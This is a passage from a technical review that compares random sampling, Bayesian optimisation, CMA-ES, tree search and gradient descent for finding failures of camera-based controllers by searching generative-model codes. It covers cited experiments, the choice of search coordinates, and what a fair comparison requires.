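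Sampling found collisions in 3,464 cells. The other 6,536 were then proved safe for every code sequence in the permitted range. No other search method could therefore have found failures in more cells, though one might have found the same failing cells with fewer rollouts.

The cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided took about 1,030 of the analysis's 1,043 GPU-hours. The remaining 6,132 cells, including all but one of the failing cells, took about 13.

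This success is weak evidence about rare failures, because collisions are common on this benchmark. All but about 150 of the failing cells contain starting states from which even full braking can't prevent a collision. The effects of the rapidly changing codes probably also average out, so the outcome of a random rollout depends mostly on where the car starts.

A fully resolved benchmark is still valuable because it shows what a search misses. When a search finds nothing, it is usually unclear whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. Here, it is known whether each cell contains a failure. For example, the earlier simulations by Cai and colleagues missed exactly one failing cell. A stricter test would give each method perhaps 20 rollouts per cell and count how many of the roughly 150 cells with only avoidable collisions it finds.

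### Does guided search beat random sampling?

No published experiment appears to run Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary search, CMA-ES, tree search and gradient descent on the same image generator with a controller in the loop. The comparisons described so far each lack part of this setup. Ghosh and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling in a closed loop, but without a camera. RADIUM's gradients passed through a hand-written renderer, and STRESSDREAM beat the best of an equal number of random clips, but with the vehicle's actions fixed.

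In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare methods on a very small budget of tests, which makes their work similar to the failure search in that respect. They looked for starting conditions and actions for which a world model predicts badly. In a block-pushing task with 12,016 possible inputs, each search could test 64 inputs, and they ran each method 64 times. The table shows how often a search found a prediction error above a fixed threshold.

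| Method | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10.9% |
| Gaussian process with a confidence-bound rule | 40.6% |
| BasinLens | 54.7% |

BasinLens combines the Gaussian process with changes to one input at a time, such as the starting position of an object. Its lead over random sampling is statistically significant, but its lead over the plain Gaussian process could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.061).

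Random sampling had a success rate of 10.9% after 64 tests, which implies that about 1 input in 550 exceeds the threshold. At that rate, it would need about 290 tests to match the Gaussian process's 40.6%, or about four and a half times as many as the Gaussian process used.

The failures in this study are a world model's wrong predictions, not a controller's wrong actions, and the inputs have physical meanings that latent codes usually lack. Shi and colleagues also found that standard search can be preferable when the variables are few or all of a similar kind.

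The advantage over random sampling also depends on the number of variables. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, tested this by giving an image generator the prompt "A vehicle" and scoring its images against a more specific description hidden from the search. Random search did nearly as well as Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES with very few variables, but much worse than both with more.

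No controller acts on these images, and the score probably changes more smoothly than a failure score does. But the result fits the taxiing example, where a small grid can cover a single constant code. More sophisticated search methods offer little advantage unless the code changes over time.

### Bayesian optimisation or CMA-ES?

Chalumeau, Bonnet and colleagues (2023) had to choose between these methods for COMPASS, the system in *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search*. COMPASS uses a neural network to plan delivery routes and factory schedules, and a latent code with 16 variables changes the network's strategy. For each new problem, the search looks for the code that gives the best plan.

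Bayesian optimisation did no better than random sampling in any of the several settings tried. CMA-ES did better than uniform sampling. Three separate CMA-ES searches in different parts of the code space improved more slowly than a single one but ended up ahead. CMA-ES added only 0.28 milliseconds of computing time to each attempt, which took about 400 milliseconds.

They suspect that the code space was too noisy for a Gaussian process to model with so few attempts. Maps of a two-variable version show sharp borders in plan quality, perhaps because the network makes one important decision differently on each side. The failure score of a camera-based controller can jump in a similar way.

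But this is weak evidence against Bayesian optimisation. The paper gives no figures for the failed attempts, and the attempts predate the 2024 work on longer length scales, which makes a difference at around 16 variables. Willis and colleagues found Bayesian optimisation useful with up to 89 variables and 1,000 evaluations, in a space built to make the score smooth. Together, the two results suggest that smoothness matters more than the number of variables.

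Chalumeau and colleagues decided against gradient descent because it can easily get stuck in local optima. They had seen this problem in an existing method that adjusts part of the network itself, but did not test gradient descent on their latent codes. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) suggests a way around this, which is to start gradient-based local search from points supplied by a sampler or a global search method. Used this way, local search was very useful for finding violations in a closed-loop simulation of a steam condenser controlled by a neural network.

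### When CMA-ES leaves the generator's range

A search can also score well by producing images that no camera would record. Sinay, Sarafian and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Gradient Learning for Black-Box Optimization*, searched the 512 latent variables of a GAN that generates faces. The score depended on whether the face had the required attributes, such as a beard, whether points such as the corners of the mouth were in the right places, and whether the GAN's discriminator, the network trained to detect artificial images, rated the image as realistic.

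With 10,000 evaluations, CMA-ES found faces whose points were close to the right places, but the discriminator rated those faces poorly. The researchers' own method, which trained a network to estimate the gradient from the scores alone, produced better faces. The researchers did not investigate why CMA-ES failed, but they suggest that the parts of the score behave too differently.

The small budget probably also contributed. With 512 variables and default settings, CMA-ES needs about 500,000 evaluations to replace 63% of its original covariance matrix. After 10,000, it has replaced about 2%, so it has learned little about which latent variables should change together.

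Another likely cause is that nothing kept the codes at a typical distance from the origin. Willis and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they ran CMA-ES directly on their image generator's noise and the generator produced only black images.

Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics*, used CMA-ES to search the codes of a network that generates robot movements, and tested each movement in a physics simulator. When the codes could have any norm, 34.1% of the movement segments the robot carried out were unlike the training data. Keeping the norm within a band of typical values cut this to 11.3%, which is within the range for human demonstrations that the network had not seen.

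Their search looks for movements that succeed, however, and the codes do not produce images.

### The choice of search coordinates

The same method can succeed or fail depending on which numbers it varies. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot controlled by a fixed neural network, which receives a latent command of 256 numbers. The search looked for commands that made the robot do things it had never trained for, such as lifting a shutter and walking through.

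The researchers compared searching the latent command directly with searching over changes to the robot's 29 joint targets. In the second case, a formula converts each desired joint change $\Delta u$ into a change in the latent command:

$$\Delta z = J^\top\big(JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I\big)^{-1}\Delta u,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the joint targets with respect to the command. The number $\lambda$ prevents huge changes to the command when it has little effect on the joints.

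They tried four search methods on three tasks, which gives 12 pairs. In 11 of them, searching over joint changes completed more stages of the task on average. These are some of the results, with ten runs per entry:

| Search | Shutter | Hurdle | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, joint changes | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cross-entropy method, latent command | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
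| Simple Gaussian search, joint changes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Simple Gaussian search, latent command | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cross-entropy method, random 29-variable part of the command | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The choice of coordinates made a large difference for the cross-entropy method, and so did the choice of search method when the coordinates were fixed. The last row shows that searching over fewer variables helps only if those variables affect the robot.

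For the taxiing aircraft, the corresponding approach is to search over desired changes in the steering angle. If $g$ is the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the two latent variables at one frame, the formula becomes

$$\Delta z = \frac{g\,\Delta\phi}{\|g\|^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Suppose $g = (2, 0.5)$ degrees per unit of code, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the target is 1 degree more steering. The code then changes by (0.44, 0.11), which increases the steering by about 0.94 degrees. If the controller hardly reacts to the code at that frame and $g$ is only (0.02, 0.005), the code changes by (0.08, 0.02). Without $\lambda$, the change would be (47, 12), far outside the permitted range.

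The search would then choose 16 numbers instead of 32. It would need derivatives through the generator and the controller at single frames, but not through the dynamics, so it would avoid the long products of Jacobians that cause trouble for gradient descent. Nobody seems to have tested this on image codes, and the humanoid experiment searched for success at a task instead of failure.

Willis and colleagues reduce the number of variables without any derivatives. They draw a few codes $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from a Gaussian prior and search only over their mixtures:

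$$z = \sum_{k=1}^K w_k z_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K w_k^2 = 1.$$

The condition on the weights keeps the norm of the mixture close to typical, as long as the code has many more variables than there are weights. The formula also works for whole code sequences. If the original sequences follow the autoregressive rule, the mixture has the same correlation between frames for any fixed set of weights. For a braking sequence converted to 952 Gaussian numbers, mixing nine sequences leaves eight free variables and keeps the norm within about 10% of its usual value. But the mixtures cover a tiny part of the full space and may contain no failures.

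### What a fair comparison needs

#### Equal computing time

Methods take very different amounts of time per rollout, so comparing them by number of rollouts can be misleading. The next table shows how many rollouts fit into an hour on one computer. It assumes that Bayesian optimisation takes 1 second to choose a code and that a gradient step takes as long as three rollouts.

| Method | Rendered simulator (6 s per rollout) | Small generator (0.01 s per rollout) |
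|---|---|---|
| Random sampling or CMA-ES | 600 | 360,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 514 | 3,564 |
| Gradient descent | not possible without derivatives | 120,000 steps |

With the rendered simulator, Bayesian optimisation runs only 14% fewer rollouts than random search on the same budget, and it can easily make up for that by choosing better codes. With the small generator it runs 99% fewer, so it would have to find about a hundred times as many failures per rollout to match random search. The budget should also include the time spent training a network to propose disturbances and tuning the method's settings.

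#### The same codes

Every method should search the same codes, with the same permitted range, starting states, and rule for how codes change between frames. Otherwise, differences in the results may come from these settings rather than the method. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of reward functions for training AI agents, is a good model for this protocol. CMA-ES and random search each tested 120 candidates from the same box of 12 variables. The researchers fixed the random candidates before they saw any search results, and they re-evaluated selected candidates afterwards.

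Swaminathan and colleagues repeated the shutter task with smaller and larger search steps for the competing methods, and none of them completed it at any step size. This makes it less likely that those methods lost because of badly chosen step sizes.

#### Several runs, including the failed ones

All these methods except a fixed grid involve chance, so a single run of each is weak evidence. Even ten runs are often too few. If one method succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives $p$ = 0.18, so the difference could easily be luck. With 7 successes against 0, the same test gives $p$ = 0.003.

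A fair comparison must also count the runs that find nothing. Swaminathan and colleagues use expected runtime, which is the total number of rollouts across all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If method A finds a failure after 200 rollouts in half of its ten runs and uses up its budget of 1,000 in the others, its expected runtime is $(5\times200+5\times1{,}000)/5 = 1{,}200$ rollouts. If method B always needs 600 rollouts, its expected runtime is 600, half of A's, although A looks three times faster if one counts only its successful runs. For random sampling without a limit on the budget, expected runtime is $1/p$.

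#### Distinct failures

Researchers comparing search methods should count distinct failures as well as report the worst score, because a search may find the same failure repeatedly. They have to decide before the test what counts as distinct. For the taxiing aircraft, they could count the cells in the 32-cell MAP-Elites archive that contain a failure.

Guided search can increase or reduce the variety of the images found, depending on what it rewards. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) measured this variety in a simulated Martian landscape. Its own method, DESIGNATE, which rewards variety, had a median diversity of 14.75, compared with 11.36 for random sampling and 9.52 for another guided method that used GAN images.

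#### Replay in another simulator

A stronger search method is also better at finding the generator's mistakes. If method A finds 100 failures, of which only 10 recur in an independent simulator, and method B finds 40, of which 30 recur, B is more useful. The main result should therefore be the number of distinct, confirmed failures per hour.

An engineer can easily repeat a drive in the original simulator when the latent variable is the sun's altitude, but not when the codes come from a GAN. Then the best available check may be to render many images under different conditions at the states where the controller went wrong, and see whether any causes a similar error.

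Testing inputs near a failure can also help show whether it is a quirk of the generator, which is more likely if the failure disappears when the code changes by 0.001. Shi and colleagues changed one input at a time by a single grid step around the worst cases they had found, and tested these neighbours with new random seeds. The average prediction error was 1.252 there and at most 0.608 around the control inputs, so the failures were not isolated points.

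### The methods side by side

In the table below, "direct" marks results from varying a generator's codes in a closed loop with a controller. "Indirect" marks results from other settings, such as single images, sensor errors or systems without a camera. Unmarked entries follow from how the method works.

| Method | Access needed | Number of variables | Rollout cost | Diversity of failures | Main weakness |
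|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Failure score | 952 code values in the braking test (direct) | Suits fast rollouts; no time spent choosing codes | Follows the prior | Needs about $3/p$ rollouts; enough for the common failures in braking (direct) |
| Bayesian optimisation | Failure score | Up to 40 with trust regions, and more with linear models (indirect) | Suits rollouts that take seconds or longer | Low unless the search avoids repeats | Jumps in the score (indirect); time to fit the model |
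| Evolutionary search | Failure score | 80 to 100 on single images (indirect) | Suits fast rollouts that run in parallel | High if an archive keeps each kind of failure | Many mutations are useless when there are many variables |
| CMA-ES | Ranking of rollouts | Tens with the full matrix; more with a diagonal one | Suits fast rollouts that run in parallel | One failure per run; separate runs find more | Drifts to codes unlike the training data (indirect) |
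| Monte Carlo tree search | Saved states or exact replay | Up to 46 choices in sequence (indirect) | Suits fast rollouts | Tends to repeat the same types (indirect) | Chooses later codes almost at random |
| Gradient descent | Derivatives of generator, controller and dynamics | 921,600 with fixed actions (indirect) | Each gradient takes up to about five times as long as a rollout (indirect) | Depends on the number of restarts | Local minima; exploits errors in learned models (indirect) |
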